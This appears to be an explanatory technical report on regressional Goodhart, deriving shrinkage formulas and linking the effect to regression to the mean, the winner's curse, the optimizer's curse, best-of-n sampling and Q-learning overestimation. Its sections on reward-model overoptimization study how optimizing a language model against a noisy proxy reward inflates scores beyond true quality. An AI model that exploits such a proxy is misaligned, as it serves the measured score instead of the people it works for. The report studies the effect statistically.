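# Regressional Goodhart and its older names: regression to the mean, the winner's curse and the optimizer's curse

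## How choosing by a noisy score produces overestimates

Regressional Goodhart is a statistical effect that appears when someone chooses among options by an imperfect measure. Part of the top-scoring option's lead usually comes from error in the measure, so its score tends to exceed its true value. A school that gives a scholarship to the applicant with the best exam mark will tend to pick an able applicant who also had a good day, and the winner's next mark will probably be lower. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) lists regressional Goodhart as one of four ways a metric can fail under optimization, and later studies of language-model training have used the name.

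The effect has older names. Statisticians call it regression to the mean, auction researchers call it the winner's curse, and decision analysts call it the optimizer's curse, a term that Smith and Winkler introduced in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). *Embedded Agency* (2019) says that regressional Goodhart is "more commonly known as" the optimizer's curse and is related to regression to the mean. Writers who use these names do not always mean the same quantity, so we need an exact account of the effect to tell whether regressional Goodhart is a new idea or a new name for an old one. The simplest such account uses two normal distributions and a few lines of algebra.

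### Proxies, reward models and best-of-n

Let V be the true value of an option, meaning how good it really is for the purposes of the person choosing. The chooser cannot observe V and has only a proxy U, a measured score that stands in for it. The difference between the two is the noise:

U = V + noise

We assume the noise averages zero and is independent of V, so good options are no more likely than bad ones to get a lucky score. Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model of regressional Goodhart has the same form, with a metric equal to the goal plus normal noise. Regressional Goodhart takes its name from Goodhart's law, an adage named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give its usual wording in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

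For a language model, the options are the answers it could give to a prompt, and the usual proxy is a reward model. Developers train this second model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which people have marked the better answer, and it learns to give the preferred answer the higher score. Human judgement serves as the true value. Because collecting enough of it is expensive, Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges. They treated its score, the gold reward, as the truth, and trained the proxy reward models on comparisons labelled by the large model.

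Developers optimize against a reward model in two main ways. Reinforcement learning changes the language model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Best-of-n sampling leaves the weights unchanged. The language model writes n answers, the reward model scores each, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) call this the default recipe for improving a model's answers at the time of use without retraining it. It is also easier to analyse than reinforcement learning because it only involves picking the highest of n scores.

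Raising n strengthens the selection. Researchers often express that strength as a KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), which measures how far the optimized model's output distribution has moved from that of the starting model. To compute it, take each output, divide its probability after optimization by its probability before, take the logarithm, and average over the outputs of the optimized model. For best-of-n the result depends on n alone. Rank all the answers the model might give by proxy score, and let u be an answer's position in that ranking, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. A single random answer is equally likely to land anywhere. The best of n has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, because any of the n answers can win and the other n − 1 must then lie below it. Averaging the logarithm of this density gives the formula that Gao and colleagues use:

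KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Because of the logarithm, the divergence grows slowly, from 3.62 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) with a hundred answers to 5.91 with a thousand. The density also shows that winners are concentrated near the top of the ranking. Gui and colleagues point out that at n = 64, about half of the winners come from the top 1% of scores.

### The shrinkage factor

Suppose V is normal with mean μ and the noise is normal with mean zero. Because V and the noise are independent, U is also normal, with mean μ and variance Var(V) + Var(noise). The chooser wants to know what true value to expect from an option that scores u.

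Write the true value's distance from the average as a fixed fraction b of the score's distance, plus a remainder W:

V − μ = b(U − μ) + W

Choose b so that W has no correlation with U. The covariance of V with U is just Var(V), since the noise is independent of V and adds nothing. The covariance of b(U − μ) with U is b times the variance of U. The two agree, and W drops out, when

b = Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(noise))

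For quantities that are jointly normal, a lack of correlation implies independence. Knowing the score therefore says nothing about W, which averages zero, and so

E[V | U = u] = μ + b(u − μ)

The number b, called the shrinkage factor, is the fraction of a score's distance from the average that the chooser should expect to be real. It equals 1 when there is no noise and approaches 0 as the noise becomes much larger than the true differences between options. Gao and colleagues state regressional Goodhart formally with this formula, adding a term for noise whose mean is not zero. They interpret it as saying that optimization goes partly into the true value and partly into the noise, in proportion to their variances.

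An unbiased score still needs this correction because it is unbiased only in the sense that, among all options with true value v, the average score is v. The chooser has to infer the true value from the score, so the relevant average is over all options with that score. If μ = 0 and Var(V) = 1, an option with a score of 3 might have a true value of 2 and a noise of +1, or a true value of 4 and a noise of −1. The two errors are equally likely, but true values near 2 are about 400 times as common as true values near 4. High scores therefore come mostly from good options whose noise was positive, rather than from better options whose noise was negative.

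### The best of 100

Let V and the noise both be normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The shrinkage factor is then 1/2, and the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. Someone draws 100 independent options and takes the one with the highest score.

The calculation needs one more quantity, the average size of the largest of n standard normal draws. Call it Mₙ. With φ for the normal density and Φ(x) for the probability that a draw falls below x, it is

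Mₙ = n ∫ x Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(x) dx

This follows as before, because any of the n draws can be the largest and the rest must lie below it. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) explains how to evaluate the integral numerically, and *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* tabulates the results, including 1.5388 for n = 10 and 2.5076 for n = 100. For n = 1,000, an approximation formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives about 3.24.

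For a normal distribution with a different standard deviation, the expected maximum is Mₙ times that standard deviation. The expected winning score among 100 options is therefore 1.41 × 2.51, or about 3.55, and the winner's expected true value is half that, about 1.77. Because the options are independent, once the chooser knows the winner's score, the 99 lower scores add no information about its true value. The shrinkage formula therefore applies to the winner just as it does to an option picked at random. The highest true value among the 100 averages 2.51, and it may well belong to a different option.

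The table repeats the calculation for 10 and 1,000 options. Its differences come from unrounded figures.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Expected winning score | Winner's expected true value | Score minus true value | Best true value available | Best available minus winner's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.54 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.51 | 0.73 |
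| 1,000 | 5.91 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.24 | 0.95 |

All the columns grow slowly with n. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), which studies best-of-n under a model with normal rewards, includes the standard bound that Mₙ never exceeds √(2 log n) and approaches that curve as n increases. Going from 100 options to 1,000 adds only about half a unit to the winner's true value.

The score splits exactly in half because the true value and the noise have equal variances. If the noise had three times the variance of the true value, b would be 1/4, and the best of 100 would have an average score of about 5.02 but an expected true value of only 1.25. In general, the winner's expected true value, measured from the average, is √b times that of the best available option. This fraction is 71% when the variances are equal and 50% with the noisier score, regardless of n.

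### Overestimate, shortfall and decline

People describe the problem with such a choice in at least three ways, and much of the confusion over names comes from failing to distinguish them. The *overestimate* is the chosen option's score minus its true value, 1.77 in the best-of-100 example. The *shortfall* is the true value of the best available option minus that of the chosen one, 0.73 in the example. A *decline* is a fall in the chosen option's true value as selection becomes stronger, as would happen if the top scorer among 1,000 options had a lower true value than the top scorer among 100.

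Authors use different terms for these gaps. Gao and colleagues use "shortfall" for the gap between predicted and actual reward, which is an overestimate in the sense just defined. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on choosing among treatments in randomized experiments, lists three existing definitions of the winner's curse. The first is the overestimate of the selected treatment, the second compares the highest estimate with the true value of the truly best treatment, and the third measures the error relative to a control. The paper distinguishes all three from regret, its term for what this report calls the shortfall. The overestimate is the sum of the second gap and the shortfall. In the best-of-100 example, the winning score exceeds the best true value available by 1.04, and that value exceeds the winner's true value by 0.73, so the overestimate is 1.77.

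An overestimate can occur even when the chooser loses nothing by the choice. Smith and Winkler (2007) give an example in a correction that replaced a faulty column of simulated results in their earlier paper. When three alternatives have the same true value, any choice is as good as any other, but the expected overestimate is 0.85, the average maximum of three standard normal errors. The bias shrinks as the true values move apart, because the choice depends more on true value and less on error. At a separation of 1.0, the chooser finds the best alternative 73% of the time and the expected overestimate is 0.54; at a separation of 3.0, the figures are 98% and 0.07.

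Conversely, removing the overestimate can leave the shortfall unchanged. Suppose the chooser replaces every score u with its shrunken version, μ + b(u − μ), and takes the option with the highest result. This is the same option as before, so the shortfall is still 0.73. The expected overestimate is now zero, because the shrunken score is by construction the average true value of options with that raw score. *Embedded Agency* makes this point about the Bayesian remedy, which may not lead to a better option because the chooser still has only the information in the proxy. *Valuing Winners* likewise observes that regret depends on which treatment the experimenter selects, not on the estimate attached to it.

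In the normal model, the winner's expected true value never declines as options are added. It equals μ plus a positive constant times Mₙ, and Mₙ rises with every additional option. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) measures decline by "normalised drop height", which is the true reward at full optimization minus the highest true reward reached along the way. This is negative if the true reward peaks and then falls. For the normal model it is zero however far the selection goes, because the peak is always at the end. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) accordingly classes a normal goal with normal error as "benign".

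That paper does not require the noise to be independent of the goal. If c is the covariance of V and the noise, the expected true value changes with the score at a rate of (Var(V) + c) / Var(U). This rate is negative only when c is below −Var(V), which means that the noise strongly tends to lower the scores of options with high true values. The paper rules this out by requiring the goal to have a larger variance than the noise, since a covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations in size. If the noise is independent, c is zero and no condition on the variances is necessary.

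V does not have to be normal either. Gui and colleagues show that if V is bounded, whatever its distribution, and the noise is independent and normal, the expected true value rises with the score at a rate equal to the variance of V given the score, divided by the variance of the noise. Neither variance can be negative, so more selection never lowers the true value on average. In the normal model, this rate equals b. The result depends on the assumptions about the noise. Gui and colleagues also find that the true value can fall as n grows if extreme errors are much more common than a normal distribution allows, or if bad options have noisier scores than good ones.

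If true value rises and then falls, independent normal noise therefore cannot be the only cause. Gao and colleagues drew this conclusion about their own experiments, in which the gold reward did fall after rising. They attributed the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, the taxonomy's category for cases where extreme scores lie outside the region in which proxy and goal were related.

### Why the highest score is still the best choice

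When the options are equally noisy, the one with the highest score still has the highest expected true value, even though its score is inflated, and more inflated the more options there are. An option's expected true value, μ + b(u − μ), rises with its score u. Shrinkage pulls all the scores toward the average by the same fraction, so their order stays the same.

Ignoring this lowers the expected true value of the option chosen. Among ten options, with V and noise again standard normal, the runner-up has an expected true value of about 0.71, against 1.09 for the winner. Its expected overestimate is also about 0.71, which is smaller than the winner's, so a chooser who cared only about avoiding disappointment might prefer it. An option picked at random has no expected overestimate, but its expected true value is zero.

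To reduce the shortfall, the chooser needs a better proxy. If the chooser measures each of the 100 options twice, with independent errors, and averages the two scores, the noise variance halves and b rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The winner's expected true value rises from 1.77 to 2.05, and the shortfall drops from 0.73 to 0.46. With only one measurement per option, the chooser would need several hundred options to reach the same expected true value.

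The rule breaks down when some scores are noisier than others, because ranking by raw score favours the noisier ones. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on automatic prompt improvement, gives each candidate its own shrinkage factor, with that candidate's noise variance in the denominator. Suppose true values are standard normal, and one option scores 3 with a noise variance of 1 while another scores 2 with a noise variance of 1/4. The factors are 0.5 and 0.8, so the expected true values are 1.5 and 1.6, and the option with the lower score is the better choice.

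The most common case of unequal noise is probably a choice between a new option and a familiar one. Suppose the chooser already has something worth 2.5, known from long use, and the best of 100 untried alternatives scores 3.55. The expected true value of that alternative is 1.77, so the chooser should keep what they have despite the higher score.

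## What statistics, auction research and decision analysis had already shown

Statisticians had the shrinkage formula by the 1920s. In 1971, petroleum engineers explained an overestimate caused by selection, and in 2006, decision analysts proved a general version of this result. Each group worked on a different problem (estimating ability from a test, bidding for oil leases, choosing among projects), so their results overlap with the normal model of the previous section to different degrees.

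### Galton's heights and Kelley's test scores

Francis Galton gave regression its name in *Regression Towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* (1886). He compared the heights of 928 adult children with those of their 205 pairs of parents. He multiplied every woman's height by 1.08 to put men and women on one scale, then averaged each couple's heights into a "mid-parent" height. The children of tall couples were typically about two-thirds as far above average as their parents, so a couple 3 inches above average typically had children about 2 inches above it. The children of short couples were closer to average in the same proportion.

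Galton attributed this to ancestry. A child inherits from earlier ancestors as well as from its parents, and he reasoned that the ancestors of a tall couple are mostly nearer the average than the couple is. But he also found the effect when going from children to parents, where ancestry cannot explain it. The mid-parents of unusually tall children deviate from the average by only about one-third as much as the children do.

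Both fractions follow from one formula. When two quantities X and Y are jointly normal, the expected value of Y changes with X at a rate of Cov(X, Y) / Var(X). The covariance is the same in both directions, but the denominator is the variance of whichever quantity is used to make the prediction. Averaging two parents halves the variance, provided that tall people do not tend to marry each other, so the rate from child to mid-parent is half the rate from mid-parent to child. Regression to the mean therefore appears whenever two quantities are imperfectly correlated and someone picks cases by one of them, even if no force pulls anything toward the average.

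The educational statistician Truman Kelley applied the idea to measurement in the 1920s. A pupil's test score X differs from the pupil's true score, the average that the pupil would get over many equivalent tests. Kelley estimated the true score as

estimated true score = r·X + (1 − r)·M

where M is the average score of the pupil's group and r is the reliability of the test, meaning the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between pupils. This is the shrinkage formula with r in place of b. On a test with an average of 60 and a reliability of 0.8, a pupil who scores 90 has an estimated true score of 84.

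Testers can find r, the shrinkage factor, without observing true scores. They give the same pupils two equivalent forms of the test, with independent errors. The covariance of the two scores equals the variance of the true scores, because the errors add nothing to it. Dividing this covariance by the variance of a single score gives the correlation between the two forms, which is r.

Kelley's formula also makes the estimate depend on the pupil's group. If the pupil who scored 90 came from a school with an average of 80, and the reliability were the same, the estimate would be 88 instead of 84. Two pupils with identical papers can therefore receive different estimates, which many people would think unfair in an examination. As predictions, the estimates are correct on average, but anyone who shrinks a score has to choose which group's average to shrink it toward.

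Animal breeders use the same factor to predict the result of selection. If the animals chosen for mating average S above the herd on a measured trait, their offspring will on average exceed the herd by R = h²S, where h² is the heritability, the share of the trait's variance due to additive genetic effects. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) study language models that revise their own instructions. They derive the expected true gain of the best-scoring candidate in a normal model and identify the result as this equation, which they trace to a 1937 book. The candidate's expected true gain is b times its measured lead, just as the offspring's expected gain is h² times the parents' lead.

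### A correction that needs only the scores

Kelley's formula shrinks every score by the same fraction, which is right when the true values and the noise are both normal. A more general formula comes from astronomy. In 1926 Frank Dyson used it to correct measurements of stellar parallax, the small shifts in a star's apparent position from which astronomers calculate its distance, and he credited it to Arthur Eddington. The statistician Herbert Robbins credited it to Maurice Tweedie in 1956, and it is now usually called Tweedie's formula. It requires normal noise with a known variance σ², but the true values can have any distribution:

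E[V | U = u] = u + σ² × (slope of log p at u)

Here p is the density of the observed scores. To derive the formula, write g for the unknown density of true values and φσ for the density of the noise. A score of u can come from any true value v, so

p(u) = ∫ g(v) φσ(u − v) dv

Differentiating a normal density with respect to u multiplies it by (v − u)/σ². The slope of p is therefore

p′(u) = ∫ [(v − u)/σ²] g(v) φσ(u − v) dv

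Dividing both sides by p(u) turns the right-hand side into an average over the true values that could have produced the score. This average equals (E[V | U = u] − u)/σ². The left-hand side becomes p′(u)/p(u), the slope of log p, and rearranging gives the formula.

The formula does not contain the unknown density g, so a chooser with thousands of scores can estimate p from the scores alone and correct each score without knowing how the true values are distributed. In the upper tail, p falls as the score rises, so the slope is negative and the formula lowers high scores, as shrinkage does.

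If the scores are normal with mean μ, the slope of log p is −(u − μ)/Var(U). Putting this into Tweedie's formula gives μ + b(u − μ), which is Kelley's estimate. Differentiating Tweedie's formula shows that the expected true value changes with the score at a rate of 1 plus σ² times the second derivative of log p. By a standard companion result, this rate equals the variance of V given the score, divided by σ². Gui and colleagues derived the same rate in 2026 to show that independent normal noise never makes the expected true value fall as the score rises.

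Robbins's 1956 paper, *An Empirical Bayes Approach to Statistics*, named the general method of learning the correction from the data. Its best-known formula deals with counts. If each person has an unknown yearly rate of events, and the number of events in a year follows a Poisson distribution (the usual model for counts of independent events), then the expected rate of someone with x events is

(x + 1) × (number of people with x + 1 events) / (number of people with x events)

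A year of records from a European car insurer shows how this works. Of 9,461 policyholders, 7,840 made no claims, 1,317 made one and 239 made two. The formula gives an expected rate of 1,317/7,840, or 0.17 claims a year, for those with no claims, and 2 × 239/1,317, or 0.36, for those with one. The insurer needs only that year's counts to make these estimates, which replace the rates of 0 and 1 it would get by taking each policyholder's record at face value.

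Bradley Efron connected this work to selection in *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011). One of his standard illustrations is a study of 6,033 genes in 52 men with prostate cancer and 50 healthy men. Each gene's score measures how differently it is expressed in the two groups, with noise of variance 1. A gene with a score of 3 has an estimated true effect of 1.31, so less than half of its score is expected to be real. The highest score is 5.29, and its estimated effect is 3.94, about three-quarters of the score. Because the fraction rises with the score, a single shrinkage factor would be wrong for at least one of these two genes. The fraction rises because a few genes have large effects, which gives the scores a longer tail than a normal distribution has.

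The correction is the same however someone came to look at a gene. Once we average over all the true values that could have produced a score of 5.29, it makes no difference that the score is the highest of 6,033. In practice we have to estimate the density from the data, which is hardest in the extreme tail, where there are few scores and the selection takes place.

Geneticists have adopted both the correction and the auction researchers' name for the problem. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner’s Curse* describes a version for studies that test very many single-letter DNA variants for an association with a disease. It estimates the density of all the test statistics, then adds to each statistic the slope of the log density at that point. An older approach, conditional likelihood, corrects the estimate for each variant without using data from the others.

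### Oil leases and the winner's curse

In 1971, Edward Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell, engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, published *Competitive Bidding in High-Risk Situations*. They began by observing that oil companies had bought drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico at sealed-bid auctions and were earning much less on their investment than they had intended, even though the region held plenty of oil and gas.

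They explained this by the way an auction picks its winner. Nobody knows how much oil lies under a tract, so every company makes its own estimate from geological data. The estimates can be right on average and still differ widely, and the company with the highest estimate tends to bid the most. Companies therefore tend to win the tracts they have overestimated and lose the ones they have underestimated. The disagreements could be large. At the 1969 sale of leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled about $900 million and the second-highest bids about $370 million.

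Suppose the tract has the same value V for every company, and each of n companies estimates it as V plus independent normal noise with standard deviation σ. The highest estimate then exceeds V by σMₙ on average, where Mₙ is again the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. With ten companies and σ = 1, the average overestimate is 1.54. It is only 1.09 when a single chooser picks the option with the highest estimate from ten options whose true values and noise both have variance 1. The overestimate is smaller in that case because the top option is usually better than average, which accounts for part of its high estimate. At the auction, all the estimates are of the same tract, so the highest one differs from the rest only in its error.

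The remedy is also different, because bidders need a second correction that someone choosing among independent options does not. Suppose each company knows that tract values are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and shrinks its own estimate by half, as the shrinkage formula recommends. The winner's shrunken estimate is still too high by 0.77 on average. Shrinkage accounts for what the company learned from its own data, but not for what it learns by winning, which is that nine other companies had lower estimates of the same tract. A company with an estimate of 2 should expect a value of 1.0 before the auction. If it learns that its estimate was the highest of ten, it should expect only about 0.37.

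The right bid also depends on what rivals do. A company that expects the others to bid cautiously can win with a lower bid, and one facing reckless rivals may do best to let them win the tract. Additional bidders increase the likely overestimate, which is a reason to bid less, but they also increase the competition, which is a reason to bid more. Capen, Clapp and Campbell advised companies to bid lower when their estimates were more uncertain, when their rivals had better information and, beyond about three bidders, when more companies took part. A person choosing among projects does not have this problem, because the projects do not respond to the choice.

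Economists therefore often reserve the term *winner's curse* for bidders who fail to make these adjustments. Max Bazerman and William Samuelson demonstrated this failure in *I Won the Auction But Don't Want the Prize* (1983). Students bid for jars of coins and other small objects, each jar worth $8. The average estimate was $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01. Bidders who fully allowed for the curse would have made money on average, even though the highest estimate was still usually too high.

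These simple auctions produce no shortfall. The tract is worth the same to every company, so no other company would have been a better match for it, and whatever the winner overpays goes to the seller.

### Postdecision disappointment

Decision analysts came to the subject through projects that turned out worse than planned. Smith and Winkler cite a two-page note by K. C. Brown, *A Note on the Apparent Bias of Net Revenue Estimates for Capital Investment Projects* (1974). Brown argued that revenue forecasts can look biased after the fact even if the forecasters were not, because a firm only carries out the projects with promising forecasts. This happens even when the firm accepts every project above a threshold, not only the best one. In the normal model with both variances equal to 1, a firm that accepts every project with a positive estimate will accept half of them, with an average estimate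 of 1.13 and an average true value of 0.56.

In *Decision Making and Postdecision Surprises* (1984), the organisation theorists Richard Harrison and James March argued that people who choose by estimates should expect this kind of disappointment even if their estimates are unbiased. They used the term *postdecision surprise* for what a decision maker receives minus what was estimated. On average, it is negative and equal in size to the overestimate.

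Smith and Winkler adopted this term in 2006. In their model, a decision maker commissions a study to estimate the value of each alternative. They define an alternative's true value as the expected value that an analysis with unlimited time and money would produce. In their example, a consulting study costs $50,000, while a full analysis might cost millions. A good project can fail through bad luck, so one outcome does not show whether the estimate was too high. The disappointment shows up in the average over many decisions.

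Their simplest example is the one with three equally good alternatives, each with a true value of exactly zero and a standard normal error in its estimate. The expected disappointment is the average maximum of three standard normal draws, which we can find without an integral. For any three numbers, the three pairwise distances add up to twice the distance between the largest and the smallest. Two independent standard normal draws are on average 2/√π apart, so the three distances average 6/√π in total and the distance from smallest to largest averages 3/√π. By symmetry the largest lies half of this above zero:

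M₃ = 3/(2√π) ≈ 0.85

The expected disappointment is proportional to the standard deviation of the estimates. If estimates of three equally good projects have a standard deviation of $10 million, a decision maker who picks the highest should expect the project to fall about $8.5 million short of its estimate. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces the figures for other numbers of alternatives, including 0.56 standard deviations for two and 1.03 for four.

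The estimates in these examples have independent errors, but real studies often use the same uncertain inputs for several alternatives. Different plans for an oil field, for example, may all depend on one estimate of the oil in place. Smith and Winkler illustrate the effect with two equally good alternatives. The analyst is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate each one by a fixed amount d. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is high 75% of the time, and the expected disappointment is d/2. If the errors are always the same, the chosen estimate is equally likely to be high or low, so the expected disappointment is zero. Only errors that differ between alternatives produce the curse, because a shared error cannot favour one alternative over another.

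The examples assume particular distributions, but the theorem does not. It requires only that each estimate be unbiased given the true values. Call the alternative with the highest estimate *chosen* and the one with the highest true value *best*. Then

estimate(chosen) − true(chosen) ≥ estimate(chosen) − true(best) ≥ estimate(best) − true(best)

The first inequality holds because no alternative has a higher true value than the best one, and the second because no alternative has a higher estimate than the chosen one. The last expression averages zero over the errors, because the best alternative is the same whatever the errors are, and its estimate is unbiased. The first expression, the overestimate, must therefore average zero or more. It averages zero only if the best alternative is certain to have the highest estimate or tie for it. The result holds even if the errors are correlated or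 have different variances, and for any error distribution with a finite mean.

The blog post *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) applies the theorem to everyday choices, such as supermarket queues that turn out slower than expected. *Valuing Winners* uses a shorter argument. Because the maximum is a convex function, the expected maximum of the estimates is at least as large as the maximum of their expected values. The highest estimate therefore exceeds the best true value on average. The overestimate of the chosen alternative is this excess plus the amount by which its true value falls short of the best, which is never negative.

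The difference between these two gaps probably also explains the faulty column in the 2006 paper, which Smith and Winkler corrected after a reader, Tim Nieman, noticed the error. They attributed the error to their simulation model but didn't say what was wrong with it. For true values of −1, 0 and 1, the column gave an expected disappointment of 0.22 instead of 0.54. The highest estimate averages about 1.22, which is 0.22 above the best true value and matches the figure first printed. The missing 0.32 is the shortfall from sometimes picking the wrong alternative. Other rows fit the same explanation.

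### Why posterior means carry no expected disappointment

Smith and Winkler proposed treating estimates with what they called disciplined skepticism. The decision maker starts with a prior distribution for the true values, updates it with the study's estimates by Bayes' rule, and ranks the alternatives by their posterior means, which are the expected true values given those estimates. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* recommends the same procedure.

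To prove that this removes the expected disappointment, let m be the posterior mean of each alternative given all the estimates. The estimates determine which alternative has the highest m, and its expected true value given those estimates is m by definition. The expected disappointment is therefore zero for every possible set of estimates, and so it is zero on average.

This does not contradict the theorem, because a posterior mean is not an unbiased estimate in the theorem's sense. It is pulled toward the prior, so for an unusually good alternative it is, on average, lower than the true value. It matches the true value on average only across all the alternatives that receive the same posterior mean.

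The guarantee holds only if the prior is right, and Ben-Haim objects that the decision maker may have no good source for a prior. With many comparable alternatives, the decision maker can derive the prior from the estimates themselves, as in Robbins's method. Smith and Winkler used hierarchical models, which treat the prior's mean and variance as unknowns and estimate them along with the true values. A year later, *Evaluation of Multilevel Decision Trees* presented a similar analysis, which its authors had developed independently.

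### A case where shrinkage reverses the ranking

Ranking by posterior means can reverse the order of the raw estimates when the noise is unequal, and whether it does depends on the prior. Suppose that true values are normal with mean 0 and variance 4. A study estimates project A at 10, with a noise variance of 12, and project B at 6, with a noise variance of 4. The shrinkage factors are different:

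- A: 4/(4 + 12) = 0.25, so its expected true value is 0.25 × 10 = 2.5
- B: 4/(4 + 4) = 0.5, so its expected true value is 0.5 × 6 = 3

The decision maker should choose B, although its estimate is 4 points lower. Someone who chose A and took its estimate at face value should expect to be disappointed by 7.5 points. But given the estimates, A's true value has a variance of 3 and B's has a variance of 2, and B has only about a 59% chance of being the better project.

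The reversal also depends on the prior. If the average project were worth 5 instead of 0, A's estimate would shrink to 6.25 and B's to 5.5, so A would be the better choice. A becomes better once the prior mean exceeds 2. If the mean stays at 0, A becomes better once the prior variance exceeds 8, because larger true differences between projects make a high estimate more believable. Two analysts who agree about the study can therefore choose different projects if they disagree about what such projects are usually worth.

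Ben-Haim proposes a rule that doesn't require a prior distribution of true values. The decision maker sets a minimum acceptable value and picks the alternative whose estimate could be wrong by the largest margin with its true value still meeting that minimum. For a single project, this margin is the estimate minus the minimum, divided by a measure of the project's uncertainty. If we use the standard deviation of the noise, a minimum of 0 gives A a margin of 2.9 and B a margin of 3.0, so the rule selects B. A minimum of 2 gives A a margin of 2.3 and B a margin of 2.0, so the rule selects A. The choice therefore depends on where the decision maker sets the minimum.

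### Which results match the normal model

Kelley's formula is the normal model's shrinkage formula in different notation. Tweedie's formula gives the same answer when the true values are normal, and it also holds when they are not. The breeder's equation also matches if we treat the inherited part of a trait as the true value and the rest as noise.

The overestimate in the normal model is the expected disappointment that Harrison and March and then Smith and Winkler studied. Hu and Tang cite both works for their formula. When errors are independent, the formula is (1 − b) times the standard deviation of the scores times Mₙ, which gives the 1.77 in the best-of-100 example. Smith and Winkler's example with three worthless alternatives is the special case in which the true values do not vary, so b is zero and the whole score is error. Their theorem covers far more than the normal model, but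 it gives only the sign of the overestimate, not its size. Their result on posterior means applies exactly to the normal model, where the posterior mean is μ + b(u − μ).

Galton's regression has the same algebra but a different meaning, because the parents' height is not a measurement of the child's height. Brown's selection of projects follows the same shrinkage formula, though a firm that accepts every promising project is not picking only the one with the highest estimate. The auction differs most from the normal model. The highest estimate is too high in both cases, but a bidder also has to allow for the rivals' information and strategies, so shrinking their own estimate is not enough.

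## The same bias in Q-learning

The decision maker in Smith and Winkler's model chooses once, but a program using Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning, takes the highest of several noisy estimates at every step. It computes further estimates from that value, so one overestimate can inflate many others. Thrun and Schwartz described this in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning* (1993), and van Hasselt proposed a remedy in *Double Q-learning* (2010).

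### How the maximum inflates the learning target

A Q-learning agent moves between states, chooses an action in each one and sometimes receives a reward. For every state s and action a it keeps a number Q(s, a), its estimate of the total reward it will collect if it takes a in s and acts as well as possible afterwards. Later rewards count for less, because each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. It then moves Q(s, a) part of the way toward

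target = r + γ × (highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′)

The second term stands for the rewards that come after this step. The agent has not yet seen them, so it uses its current estimate, a practice called bootstrapping.

A correct target would contain the true value of the best action in s′, but the agent only has estimates. Suppose s′ has five actions, all worth 0, and each estimate has an independent normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the five averages 1.16, so the target is too high by 1.16γ on average. So far, the calculation is the same as Smith and Winkler's for equally good alternatives.

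The agent now moves Q(s, a) toward the inflated target. When it later updates an action that leads to s, it takes the maximum over the values in s. That maximum favours actions with inflated values, and the errors in s add further bias. The overestimate therefore spreads from each state to the states that lead to it. *Double Q-learning for Value-based Deep Reinforcement Learning, Revisited* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) describes this as a positive feedback loop. It treats the optimizer's curse as the same thing as *maximization bias*, the textbook name for the effect in reinforcement learning.

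### Thrun and Schwartz on overestimation

Thrun and Schwartz wanted to explain why Q-learning often failed when researchers replaced the table of values with a neural network, even if the network was capable of representing good values. A network generalizes from the states it has seen to similar ones, which leaves small errors in its estimates. Thrun and Schwartz modelled these errors as independent and uniformly distributed between −ε and ε. The largest of n uniform draws lies on average n/(n + 1) of the way from the bottom of the range to the top. If all n actions in a state are equally good, the highest estimate is therefore too high by

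c = −ε + 2ε × n/(n + 1) = ε(n − 1)/(n + 1)

and the target is too high by γc. The bias is smaller when the actions differ in value, and it vanishes if the best action leads the others by more than 2ε. Thrun and Schwartz expected it to be close to its maximum in navigation, where many movements lead to places of about equal merit, and closer to zero in games, which often have few good moves.

The errors build up along a path to a goal. In this example, the agent receives a reward of 1 at the goal, and every step adds the full overestimate c. If an action on the path has an estimated value of q, the action before it has an estimated value of γ(q + c). With five actions to choose from at each step and ε = 0.1, c is 0.067. The table shows the resulting values for two discount factors.

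| Steps before the final action | True value, γ = 0.9 | Estimate, γ = 0.9 | True value, γ = 0.95 | Estimate, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 1.01 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 1.03 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 1.04 |

At γ = 0.9 the estimates are too high, but they still rise toward the goal, so the agent can reach it by following them. At γ = 0.95 they rise as the agent moves away from the goal. The order reverses when γ(1 + c) exceeds 1, which in this example means a discount factor above 0.9375. The overestimate never changed which option was the best choice in the normal model, but it can here because the inflated values enter later comparisons.

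A low discount factor can also cause failure. On a path of length L, the first action has a true value of γᴸ and the second γᴸ⁻¹. Even if the agent has learned every value except the first correctly, it can still get the order wrong if the overestimate of the first action, γc, is larger than the difference between these two values. The difference is small when γ is near 1, because there is little discounting, and when γ is near 0, because both values are close to zero. With five actions, ε = 0.05 and L = 10, the discount factor must lie between about 0.80 and 0.95. For L = 60, no discount factor works unless ε is below 0.0094, less than 1% of the reward. These are worst-case bounds, since they assume the actions in each state are equally good.

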